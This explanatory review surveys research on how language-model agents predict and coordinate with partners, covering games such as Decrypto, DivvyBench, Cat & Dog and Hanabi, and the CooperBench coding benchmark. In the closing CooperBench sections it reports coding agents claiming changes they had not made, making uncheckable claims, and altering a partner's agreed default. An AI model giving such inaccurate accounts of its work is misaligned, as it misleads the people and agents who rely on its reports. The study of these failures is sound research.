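Much of the apparent skill at prediction disappears under strict scoring. Even at the highest score in the last two columns, nearly two in three predictions were wrong. When the robot also had to name the right object and destination, its best strict score was 23.2%.

In a control experiment with the two Llama models, Szlatincsán and colleagues gave both agents complete knowledge of every object at all times. When the larger model's agents could also see each other, the robot's lenient score rose by 8.6 points and the human's by 6.6, but their strict scores fell by 0.3 and 2.8. Seeing the partner helped these agents recognise what it was doing but not anticipate what it would do next.

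These scores should also be compared with simple guessing. Once an agent declares that it is done, "done" is the only correct prediction under either scoring method. In DeepSeek's runs with neither feature switched on, the robot made 39% of its predictions after the human had finished. It would have scored at least 39% by answering "done" every time, well above the 27.9% it achieved under lenient scoring.

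### Why predictions might do harm

Szlatincsán and colleagues think the agents acted too readily on wrong predictions. If the robot expects the human to fetch the cup, it may leave the cup alone, and if the human does something else, nobody fetches it. Prediction reduced unnecessary rearrangements in 11 of the 16 comparisons, as one would expect if the agents were leaving work to each other. DeepSeek's success also fell less when it predicted better. As the robot's lenient score rose from 27.9% to 37.1%, 43.8% and 49.0% across the four settings, the drop in success shrank from 7.1 points to 6.6, 5.2 and 2.4.

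This is suggestive, but the features that improved DeepSeek's predictions also gave it more information about the home, which may have reduced its losses in other ways. The Llama models' losses did not shrink as their predictions improved. A more direct test would give agents both right and wrong predictions and measure how their success changed.

Another possibility is that the harm came from the extra work of predicting. The prompt is longer because it must describe the partner's possible actions, and every prediction stays in the agent's history. The agents could write at most 250 tokens per decision, so thinking about the partner may have left less room for thinking about their own move. Prompt length alone is unlikely to explain the results, since descriptions of the partner's behaviour also lengthen the prompt, and Gemini and DeepSeek had their highest success rates with those descriptions.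 Szlatincsán and colleagues did not test an equally long but irrelevant exercise, which would have shown whether the harm came from predicting the partner or from any additional task.

Weak models might also be unable to use predictions that would help stronger ones. General ability did not protect DeepSeek, which completed the most tasks without prediction and lost the most with it. In the control with complete object knowledge, however, the larger Llama model lost only 1.6 and 0.6 points, while the smaller one lost 6.2 and 2.3. None of the four models was among the strongest available in October 2026, and 250 tokens are too few for the long reasoning that made models nearly perfect in Ackerman's game about telling and asking. Leading models with more tokens for reasoning might benefit from predicting their partners.

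In the control, the agents knew where everything was, yet success still fell with prediction in all four comparisons. Being unable to find out what is happening elsewhere in the home therefore can't be the only reason prediction hurts.

Agents mentioned their partners in 10% to 53% of decisions when they did not have to make predictions, and in 55% to 100% when they did. Without this requirement, the models that mentioned their partners more also completed more tasks. Frequent mentions are weak evidence of good teamwork when the prompt requires them, though an experimenter reading an agent's reasoning could mistake them for strong evidence.

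### Checking a prediction against events

An agent can reduce the harm from a wrong prediction by dropping the prediction when the partner does something unexpected. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built such an agent for the cooking game Overcooked. A language model chooses the agent's jobs, while an ordinary program estimates which job the partner is doing.

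The program gives each possible job a probability. Each time the partner moves, the program multiplies each probability by the chance that a cook doing that job would move that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be fetching onions or plates, and the chance that it steps towards the onions is 0.8 if it is fetching onions and 0.2 if it is fetching plates. After one such step, the probability that it is fetching onions is 0.8, and after two it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

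If the partner then heads for the plates, its movements become unlikely under the program's best guess, so the agent interrupts its job and prompts the language model for a new plan. It does this only when its earlier guess was stable and confident, because one odd step may mean nothing. Simpler rules, such as replanning at regular intervals, could earn a similar reward only by replanning more than 100 times per game, far more often than this agent did.

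The program identifies the partner's current job by predicting small movements. Under strict scoring, naming that job would count as recognition, not anticipation. The agent could still use this knowledge to anticipate, for instance by fetching a plate because it expects its partner to finish the soup.

### Predicting what a partner will infer

Sometimes an agent has to predict what its partner will think. Suppose a rule forbids Ana to name colours. Before she sends Ben the message "like a clear sky", she has to predict that he will think of blue.

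*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests whether language-model agents anticipate their partners, using a board game in which a hint must be clear to a teammate but obscure to an eavesdropper. A hinter and a guesser share four numbered keywords, such as 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane. On each turn, the hinter draws a secret code of three different digits and gives a hint for each. For the code 2-3-4, the hints might be "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The guesser and the eavesdropper each try to work out the code, and then everyone learns the answer.

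The eavesdropper never sees the keywords but can collect the hints. If "lightning" and "Zeus" both stood for 3, a later hint about storms probably stands for 3 as well. The pair loses after two wrong guesses by the guesser or two correct guesses by the eavesdropper, and wins by surviving eight turns.

A good guesser also considers why the hinter chose these hints. Suppose they are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". Stars run on nuclear fusion, but fusion is also a kind of jazz, so the code could be 1-3-4 or 2-3-4. Lupu and colleagues model the guesser's reasoning with a formula that, in its simplest form, is

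P(code) ∝ L(code) × (1 − E(code))

where L is the probability of the code if one considers only what the hints mean, E is the probability that the eavesdropper would give it, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. L is 0.5 for each code here. Suppose earlier hints about music would lead the eavesdropper to choose 2-3-4 with probability 0.6 and 1-3-4 with probability 0.1. The two results are then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and after rescaling, 1-3-4 has a probability of 69%. The guesser prefers it because a careful hinter would have avoided "fusion" if it meant jazz. This requires a picture of what the hinter thinks the eavesdropper thinks.

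The language models' hints were clear but too easy to intercept. Lupu and colleagues found that when GPT-4o played both hinter and guesser against a Llama 3.1 70B eavesdropper, no games ended in misunderstandings and 96% ended in interceptions. The games lasted four turns on average.

Two simple programs did better. Each uses a word embedding, a table that gives similar lists of numbers to words with similar uses. The hinter picks one of the 16 words closest to a keyword, and the guesser picks the keyword closest to the hint. Pairs using the same table, either GloVe or Word2Vec, had no misunderstandings, and their games lasted about five and a half turns. Which words are close to each other can vary widely between tables. The 50th closest word to "fire" in GloVe is "oil", which is not among the closest 1,000 in Word2Vec. When the hinter could choose from more than 128 words per keyword, most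 games played by partners with different tables ended in misunderstandings.

Lupu and colleagues also recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against a Llama 3.1 70B eavesdropper. They then replayed the people's hints with a program in place of the human guesser.

| Guesser, with hints from people | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 17% | 6.6 |
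| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 3.0 |
| GloVe program | 0% | 3.1 |
| Word2Vec program | 0% | 2.7 |

The word-embedding programs, which did very well with copies of themselves, never won with hints from people. The comparison also favours the human guessers, because the hinters were writing for them and could respond to their mistakes, while the replayed hints could not be adapted to a new guesser. The human success rate is also very uncertain because it comes from only ten games, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%.

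Language models did better as eavesdroppers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 took that role in the replays, the human pairs won only 20% of their games. These models were evidently good at interpreting hints, but they had more trouble choosing hints that an eavesdropper would not understand.

### Psychology tests inside the game

To investigate this problem, Lupu and colleagues adapted two tests for children. In the first, a child opens a box of Smarties, finds pencils inside, and must say what they thought was in the box before opening it, or what another child would think. In the Decrypto version, the eavesdropper first guesses the four keywords. In separate prompts, it then learns the real keywords and must say what it had thought they were, or what a second eavesdropper would think.

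To pass the easy version, a model only had to give an answer that differed from the real keywords, and most models did well. To pass the strict version, it had to give exactly the same four words as its original guess, and no model did this more than 10% of the time. The strict version may be too demanding, because the model could not see its original guess when it answered, and a second eavesdropper could reasonably guess "storm" where the first guessed "lightning".

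The second test is closer to the game itself. After giving its hints, the hinter had to predict the eavesdropper's guess. GPT-4o and three reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, predicted on nearly every turn that the eavesdropper would find the right code, but the eavesdropper found it on only about 52% of turns. The models predicted success even on the first turn, when the eavesdropper had no earlier hints to use and a 1 in 24 chance of guessing correctly. Reminding them in the prompt that the eavesdropper did not know the keywords made no difference. The models seem to have judged the hints using information that only they and their teammate had, as Ana would if she wrote "press the button".

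Llama 3.1 70B, an older model without special training in reasoning, was the only one to point out that at first the eavesdropper could only guess. Yet it predicted the actual guesses less accurately than the other models did. An agent that always predicts the true code is right whenever the eavesdropper intercepts it, which happened about 52% of the time here. The accuracy score therefore rewards agents for ignoring the eavesdropper's point of view, which is the mistake the test is meant to reveal.

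Lupu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are significantly worse at these tests than older models. A summary of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* for the 2026 ICML conference compares the models' gaps to those of children under five. However, the comparison across generations depends largely on one older model, and the newest models in the published results date from early 2025. GPT-5 later outperformed people in the belief-arranging test by Slater and colleagues, though that test didn't involve interpreting hints.

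*Beneath the Surface* (2026) uses a newer hint game with no eavesdropper. A model sees a target number from 0 to 100 on a scale such as "ephemeral to permanent" and must give a clue that leads its teammate to that number. It has to predict whether "a marriage" will make the teammate think of 60 or 90, whereas in Decrypto a rough association is enough to pick out one of four keywords. The models differed little in how well they gave clues, and their errors seemed to come mostly from misjudging how the teammate would interpret them.

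## Partners that reason alike or at different depths

Suppose Ana and Ben leave their rooms and reach a hall with two exits, left and right, each wide enough for one. They choose at the same moment and cannot talk. If they choose the same exit, they collide and choose again on the next turn. If each picks at random, they collide half the time and need two turns on average.

If Ana and Ben are copies of one model, see the same hall and reason without randomness, they always choose the same exit and keep colliding. Predicting each other does not help, because each prediction is wrong when the partner has made the same one. After a collision at the left exit, Ana may expect Ben to try left again, so she switches to the right. Ben reasons the same way and also switches. If each instead expects the other to switch, both stay at the left exit and collide again.

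Randomness helps only up to a point, because if both copies choose left with the same probability *p*, they take different exits with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/2. If an exit instead opens only when both push on it, they need to choose the same one. The probability of that is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which reaches 1 if both always choose left. Copies are therefore much better suited to tasks that reward the same choice than to tasks that require different ones.

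### Dividing targets and sharing them

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call this problem the symmetry trap and measure it with a test, DivvyBench. Two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. They choose simultaneously and exchange no messages, but they can see each other's earlier choices. In "Competitive" episodes, an agent gets a target only if its partner does not choose it on the same step. In "Cooperative" episodes, both must choose the same target on the same step. "Mixed" episodes contain both kinds of target. Despite the names, the agents share a goal in all three.

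Both agents ran the same model, Qwen3.5-35B, and their prompts differed only in a line naming one agent Leader and the other Follower. The table shows the percentage of episodes the agents completed with each of three ways of reasoning, out of 150 episodes of each kind.

| Way of reasoning | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 |
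| Predict the partner, then choose the best reply | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

Predicting the partner helped when the agents had to differ and hurt when they had to match. The predictions were right about 30% of the time in Competitive episodes and more than 90% of the time in Cooperative ones. Seeing the partner's earlier choices did not make them more accurate. In a Competitive episode without collisions, six targets remain after the first step, then four, then two, and random guesses among them would be right 31% of the time on average. Collisions change this figure somewhat, but the agents probably did little better than guessing.

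A wrong prediction can still be useful here. If Ana expects Ben to take the red ball and therefore takes the blue one, they succeed unless he also takes the blue one. Acting on predictions can also make them wrong. If each expects the other to take the red ball and so avoids it, neither takes it and both predictions are wrong.

The high accuracy in Cooperative episodes is weak evidence of insight into the partner. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the order in which one agent saw the targets, the predicting agents' success in these episodes fell from 86.7% to 1.3%. Agents that chose the most useful action fell from 96.7% to zero, while their success in Competitive episodes rose from 40.7% to 94.7%. The agents had apparently been choosing targets near the top of their own lists, even though the rules stated that the two lists might be in different orders. Such choices are easy to predict when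 the lists are the same.

In Theory of Scene, the method that did best, each agent works out whether a target requires the team to meet, split up or take turns, and whether the roles already divide the work. It then plans how the whole team will divide the work and takes the part that goes with its own role, without predicting what its partner will do. In the hall, for instance, both agents could conclude that the Leader should take the first exit and the Follower the second.

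The method depends on the agents having different labels. With all randomness switched off, it completed 0.7% of Competitive episodes when the agents had identical descriptions, 92.7% when they were called A0 and A1, and 100% when they were called Leader and Follower. Labels alone were not enough. In the tabletop version with no randomness, agents called Leader and Follower completed no Competitive episodes without the method.

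The method is partly an agreement made in advance, because both prompts contain the same instructions for dividing work. But the partner does not seem to need those instructions. When one agent used the method and the other chose the most useful action, the pair still completed 97.3% of episodes.

The trap is also less severe for some models. Pairs of GPT-OSS-20B agents completed 92.7% of Competitive episodes without predicting each other or using the new method. Prediction worked better when the partner was a different, capable model. With prediction, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B had an average success rate of 71.1% across the three kinds of episode. The rate was 83.8% when Qwen3.5-35B was paired with Gemma-4-26B and 66.2% when it was paired with the weaker Qwen3.5-9B.

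### Groups told to think about each other

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; ICLR 2026) reports a more encouraging effect of thinking about others. Ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see each other's guesses and do not know the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

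Riedl (2026) gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If all ten guess 5, the total is 50, and if all guess 6, it is 60. A group of identical agents swings back and forth between these totals. The group can reach 55 only if its members guess differently, for example if five guess 5 and the other five guess 6.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent its own persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

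Groups with this instruction were more stable. The current guesses of three agents reliably helped predict the group's next error only in these groups. Their agents also differed more consistently from one another, with some tending to guess higher than others. Yet the share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl also tested whether the instruction improved success indirectly, by making the agents' guesses more complementary, and the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The study is good evidence that the instruction changes group behavior but weak evidence that it improves success.

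These results are compatible with the failures in DivvyBench, because the set-ups differ in several ways:

- Riedl's agents had personas, which gave them a reason to behave differently. He did not test the instruction without personas.
- The instruction went beyond prediction. It told agents to consider which roles the others might be playing and to complement them.
- Errors can cancel out in a sum. If one agent guesses too high and another too low, the total may still be right, whereas two agents that choose the same ball in a Competitive episode get nothing.
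- Riedl measured stability as well as success, and stability is where the instruction had its clearest effect.

Thinking about its partners could also stop an agent from acting. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning after learning that 8 had been too low and 9 too high. Some of these agents did not realise that their partners might have changed their guesses between rounds. Others realised this but kept revising their estimates of what their partners would do. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering it more than once.

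### Copies that know they are copies

An agent might do better if it knows that its partner is a copy of itself, since it can then predict the partner by examining its own reasoning. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with single-round games. Thirteen models played against copies of themselves without exchanging messages, and the prompt told each player that the other was running the same model.

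The experimenters compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. In the hall, choosing an exit at random is an equilibrium for two players who cannot tell themselves apart, and it succeeds half the time. This would score 0 on the scale that Sinishaw and colleagues use, where the best possible outcome scores 1 and the worst −1. Two copies that always chose the same exit would score −1.

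Most models beat the equilibrium in games that rewarded matching choices. Games that required different choices were the hardest for the 11 open-weight models, which had at most 14 billion parameters. Three versions of Gemma scored below −0.5 in these games, although they did well at matching. Being alike hurt these models when they had to choose differently, and knowing about the similarity did not solve the problem.

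The two commercial models did much better. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best possible outcome in five of the seven kinds of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that required different choices. Two copies that choose independently with the same probabilities could not score this high, since they would take different exits at most half the time. The players must therefore have used some difference between them. The software queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and these labels could serve the same purpose as Leader and Follower. But Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player number to break the tie, so it is unclear what these models relied on.

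Larger groups were harder for the models. In games between two teams of two or three agents each, most of the open-weight models scored below the equilibrium in most kinds of game, and nearly all scores fell further with three actions instead of two. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two commercial models in these games because of cost.

### Focal points

Partners who only have to match still need a way to settle on one option. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. All 100 ways of matching are equally good, yet people often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. They stand out to everyone for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

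*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment from 2025, tested whether five models from different companies share focal points. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each answered 75 short prompts, such as "An island". Each was told it would earn a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer.

All five models chose 7 as a number between 1 and 10, and all five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Four named Springfield as a minor town in the USA. But Grok 4 named itself when asked for an AI model. When asked for an animal, it answered "llama", while the others chose a dog or a cat. GPT-5 did best, matching an average of 1.84 of the other four models per prompt. On average, two models agreed on about 43% of prompts.

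The models may have agreed because they worked out what the others would say, or simply because they learned similar habits from similar text. Their written reasoning shows that they understood the game, and Claude explicitly looked for a "Schelling point". But the experiment had no version in which the models answered without trying to match, so it cannot show how much their reasoning contributed.

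Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, using 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The three instructions were to pick any answer, to guess what somebody else would pick, and to coordinate with somebody else. They measured success by how often two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer.

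The models agreed with each other more than people did when they only had to pick, but their advantage shrank when they had to guess or coordinate. When coordinating, they were still competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People seem to drop their personal preferences when they need to match a stranger, while much of the models' agreement was there before they tried to coordinate.

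More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option on the list, although Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options. The models did better when prompted to choose the answer most culturally relevant to humans, matching or outperforming the human participants on both sets of questions.

A focal point that helps partners meet can make them collide when they have to separate. If the left exit stands out to both Ana and Ben, they will run into each other there. They need a rule for dividing the exits that stands out to both of them, such as each taking the nearer one.

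### Conventions and unfamiliar partners

When no option stands out, partners can still coordinate if they have a convention, an arbitrary rule that works only if all partners follow it, such as driving on the left. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without a chance to agree on conventions first. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied it with small games, including Cat & Dog, in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*.

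Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is on the other side of a wall. Alice can turn on a lamp on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses the team 5 points, or end the game, which earns 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stops, which earns half a point.

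If Alice and Bob both know that a lit lamp means "cat", they earn 10 points every time. The opposite convention works just as well. Removing the wall lets Bob see the animal and guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Suppose Alice expects Bob to guess and thinks he will interpret the lamp as she intends with probability *q*. Using the lamp then earns 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 points on average, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above 3/4. With a stranger who is equally likely to follow either convention, *q* is 1/2 and the lamp earns nothing on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

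Many models used the lamp even though the prompt explained that they would play with independently developed agents. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used a lit lamp for the cat, so it did well when paired with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini noted that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but still used its usual convention. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning of a lit lamp was "dog". Some models turned the lamp on regardless of which animal they saw, so it gave Bob no information.

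Hayler and colleagues also told models that they were playing with an identical copy. The models did worse, although a model with a stable idea of the natural convention should have benefited. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%. In the other cases it always turned the lamp on, regardless of the animal, evidently relying on its copy to understand a signal that carried no information.

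Stronger models and longer reasoning did not reliably solve the problem. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 removed it 0% of the time with low reasoning effort and 74% with high effort. Grok 4.5 improved from 26% to 49%, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11%.

These failures do not show exactly what the models misunderstood. An agent might recognise that there is no shared convention but misjudge how Bob will read the lamp, or it might never notice that a convention is missing. Hayler and colleagues think both problems contributed. They also found that the models tended to avoid giving up 5 points to remove the wall.

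Adding a short shared rule to the prompt helped a great deal. Under the rule, agents had to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that an equally good alternative could replace. All 16 pairings of four models then earned exactly 5 points in every game, after averaging between −1 and 7 points without the rule.

The rule also prevented agents from creating useful conventions. In a version with ten rounds, partners can learn what a signal means in early rounds and use it later. Without the rule, GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points with a copy of itself, but 16% of its games ended below the 50 points it could have earned safely. With the rule, it earned exactly 50 every time.

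The same rule does not help in the hall, which has no safe option like removing the wall. Ana and Ben need a division such as "Ana left, Ben right" to get out, but the choice is arbitrary because the opposite would work equally well. When Yuan and colleagues gave the rule to agents in DivvyBench, the agents completed only 57.3% of Competitive episodes and 36.0% of Mixed ones.

Hayler and colleagues saw similar misunderstandings in a small version of Hanabi, with three colours, three numbers, three hint tokens and no wrong plays allowed. Experienced Hanabi players often follow the convention that hints should only point out cards worth playing. Many games failed because the agent receiving a hint assumed this convention and the agent giving the hint did not. The language models scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 points that trained agents had achieved, and the rule against arbitrary conventions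 did not improve their scores.

The models did much better when a signal's meaning was less arbitrary. In another game, one player shows a card from its own hand to indicate a target card in its partner's hand. If the player holds a card with the same features as the target, showing it is an obvious hint. Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target, and the partner must rule out the cards that a different hint would have indicated. Four models won between 75% and 100% of games even in the hardest situations tested. They can evidently reason about why a partner chose a signal, at least when the cards' features limit what the signal could mean.

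### When one agent looks further ahead

Partners can also collide because of how many steps of each other's reasoning they consider. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this number the order of theory of mind. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings. An order-1 agent assumes its partner has order 0 and chooses the best reply. An order-2 agent assumes its partner has order 1, and so on.

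Suppose Ana and Ben have just collided at the left exit. The next move of each depends on its order:

| Order | What the agent expects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The partner will choose left again | Switches to the right |
| 1 | The partner has order 0 and will switch | Stays on the left |
| 2 | The partner has order 1 and will stay | Switches to the right |

Two agents of order 0 collide because both switch, and two of order 1 collide because both stay. An agent of order 2 behaves just like one of order 0, so a pair with these orders also collides, even though one agent looks further ahead. The agents separate only if one has order 1 and the other has order 0 or 2.

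Mu and colleagues tested this with a repeated game that works like the hall. Two agents each choose A or B in each of 15 rounds, and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ, for a maximum of 75. Every game starts just after a failed round, and the agents remember only the previous round. The prompts made Llama 3.3 70B reason to a particular order. Mu and colleagues also tested the same pairs in a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen and counted the steps needed to finish, up to a limit of 100.

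| Orders of the two agents | Points in the repeated game | Steps in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 50 |

Results from the repeated game match the theory exactly, and the Overcooked results show the same pattern in a task with many more actions. Two agents that reason about each other's thinking can therefore do worse than a pair in which one agent ignores what its partner is thinking.

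To avoid such failures, Mu and colleagues built an agent that estimates its partner's order from experience. In each round, it works out what a partner of order 0, 1 or 2 would do. It selects one of these predictions, chooses the best reply and then checks all three against the partner's actual move. They tried two ways of selecting the prediction:

- **Follow-the-Leader** uses the order that has made the fewest wrong predictions so far.
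- **Hedge** gives each order a weight, multiplies the weight by about 0.37 after every wrong prediction, and draws an order at random in proportion to the weights.

Suppose the partner has order 1. After the first round, the predictions for orders 0 and 2 have each been wrong once. Under Hedge, their weights are now 0.37 each, while order 1 still has a weight of 1. The agent will choose order 1 with probability 1 / 1.74, or about 58%. After another such round, the probability is about 79%.

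With partners of a fixed order, both versions earned at least 70 points on average. But two adaptive agents using Follow-the-Leader earned nothing, because they adapted to each other in the same way at the same time. For example, suppose that they treat their partner as order 0 whenever there is a tie. At first, each expects the other to switch, so both stay. Each then concludes that the other has order 1 and will stay again, so both switch. Every order has now made one wrong prediction, which restores the tie, so the same two rounds repeat forever.

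Two agents using Hedge earned 68 points on average, because the random draws eventually led them to make different choices, and they could then continue to choose differently. The randomness slightly lowers the score when the partner is predictable. With a partner of order 0, Follow-the-Leader earned all 75 points and Hedge about 73.

The order matters less when there are more ways to succeed. In a version with three options, an agent can avoid its partner's choice by picking either of the other two. Pairs whose orders did not fit together earned 41 to 66 points, and pairs whose orders did fit earned 47 to 74. Mu and colleagues also made the model's output more random in this version, so the extra option may not account for the whole change.

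An adaptive agent needs several rounds to learn how its partner reasons, but some tasks allow only one. If Ana misjudges how Ben reasons in the original door puzzle, she may not find out until he has used his only press.

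## Failures of expectation and how they are identified

When Ana and Ben fail to get out, the experimenter has to work out what went wrong from a log of what each of them saw, wrote and did. An expectation failure is a failed run in which an agent acted with a wrong idea, or no idea, of what its partner knew or was doing. In a communication failure, an agent never sent a fact that its partner needed. In a commitment failure, an agent didn't do something it had promised to do.

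### Four failed games

In this example of a communication failure, Ana's door needs red and Ben's needs blue. Ben writes that his door needs blue, and Ana presses blue, but she never tells him that hers needs red. Ben waits, then guesses green on the last turn, and Ana stays locked in.

In another game, both players send their colours at once. Ben answers "I'll press red now" and then never presses anything. He had the information he needed, and Ana had good reason to rely on him, so this is a commitment failure.

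An expectation failure is easiest to see in the earlier version of the puzzle, where Ana starts five steps from her door and an open door soon locks again. They exchange colours, and Ben writes that he will press red on turn 10, which he does. Ana sets off only when she hears the lock click, and she gets there too late. Ben had told her everything she needed, but she acted as if he had never mentioned turn 10.

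The last game shows all three kinds of failure. Ana writes that she will send her colour as soon as she has pressed Ben's button. Ben replies that his door needs blue and that he will save his press until he hears from her. Ana presses blue, walks to her door and waits there until the turns run out. She never sends her colour, which is a communication failure, and also a commitment failure because she had promised to send it. She waits at the door as if Ben were about to press, although he had told her he wasn't, which is an expectation failure.

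The labels overlap because a missing message, a broken promise and a wrong idea about a partner can all occur in the same game, and the wrong idea can cause either of the other two. The log would look the same whether Ana stayed silent because she thought Ben could see her wall or because she had lost track of what she had already sent.

### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) introduced these three labels to explain why pairs of coding agents fail. Its 652 tasks use projects from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, the two agents read descriptions of different features to add to the same project. Each agent works on its own copy of the code, which its partner cannot see. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears in the partner's next prompt.

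Each agent can take at most 100 actions. Software then merges the two sets of changes, using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts such as differences in formatting, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and Khatua and colleagues checked that a joint solution exists. But the features touch the same parts of the program, and in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged directly.

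The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, rounded to whole numbers. In the solo baseline, one agent received both descriptions and wrote both features.

| Model | One agent | Pair with messages | Pair without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 | 27 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22 | 13 | 15 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6 | 5 | 3 |

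Every model did worse in pairs than alone, and exchanging messages made no significant difference to how well they did. Some agents used as many as 20% of their steps for messages, and the messages reduced clashes. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs solved 14% of tasks when they couldn't communicate and 20% when they could. But with more forgiving ways of merging, both groups reached 28%. Much of the agents' talk evidently dealt with problems that a merging program could solve.

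In one pair, each agent had to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups. Agent 1's option would treat capital and small letters as different, and had to be off by default. Agent 2's would reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. To avoid a clash, Agent 2 put both options into its own copy and reported that Agent 1's option was on by default. Agent 1 did not object, although it had said that the option should be off.

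Larger teams did worse still. On 46 selected tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. People do not seem to have the same trouble. In the version of the study for the October 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Even when each agent could write its own feature alone, pairs running the best models failed about half the time.

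The gap is smaller for a newer model, GPT-5.5. In results published in May on the project's reports site, CooperBench (2026), one agent solved 56% of the tasks and pairs solved 51%. These pairs could also copy each other's code through a shared version-control system, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone. The shared system also created a new problem in 32% of pairs, where both agents submitted identical code. The site attributes this to agents copying from each other until only one of the two features was left.

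Newer models still often fail when tasks are harder to combine. For *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 85 pairs of tasks that require incompatible changes to the same code unless an agent finds a design that satisfies both. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both descriptions solved 62% of the pairs, while two agents working in parallel without knowing about each other solved 16%. Telling each agent that it had a partner did not help significantly, and letting the agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss.

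### Ten symptoms and three causes

Khatua and colleagues first sorted failures by observable symptoms. They read failed runs, listed ten symptoms and had GPT-5 apply the list to every failed run from all five models. For each run, GPT-5 considered the messages, code and test results, chose a main symptom and gave short pieces of evidence for it.

| Main symptom | What happened | Share of failures (%) |
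|---|---|---|
| Work overlap | Both agents wrote the same functionality, and details got lost | 33.2 |
| Divergent architecture | The two designs did not fit together, even if the code merged cleanly | 29.7 |
| Repetition | Messages added little to what the partner already knew | 14.7 |
| Unresponsiveness | An agent did not answer a direct question | 8.7 |
| Unverifiable claims | An agent reported a change in a way its partner could not check | 4.3 |
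| Broken commitment | An agent said it had made a change that was missing | 3.7 |
| Dependency access | Nobody warned that the merged parts might not load together | 1.7 |
| Placeholder misuse | An agent did not use the agreed place for joining the code | 1.5 |
| Parameter flow | An agent relied on an outdated version of an interface | 1.3 |
| Timing dependency | The agents agreed on an order of steps that the merged code did not follow | 1.1 |

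To check GPT-5's labels, human experts independently labelled 50 randomly chosen runs. Their labels matched GPT-5's on 48 of them, or 96% (95% confidence interval 86% to 99%).

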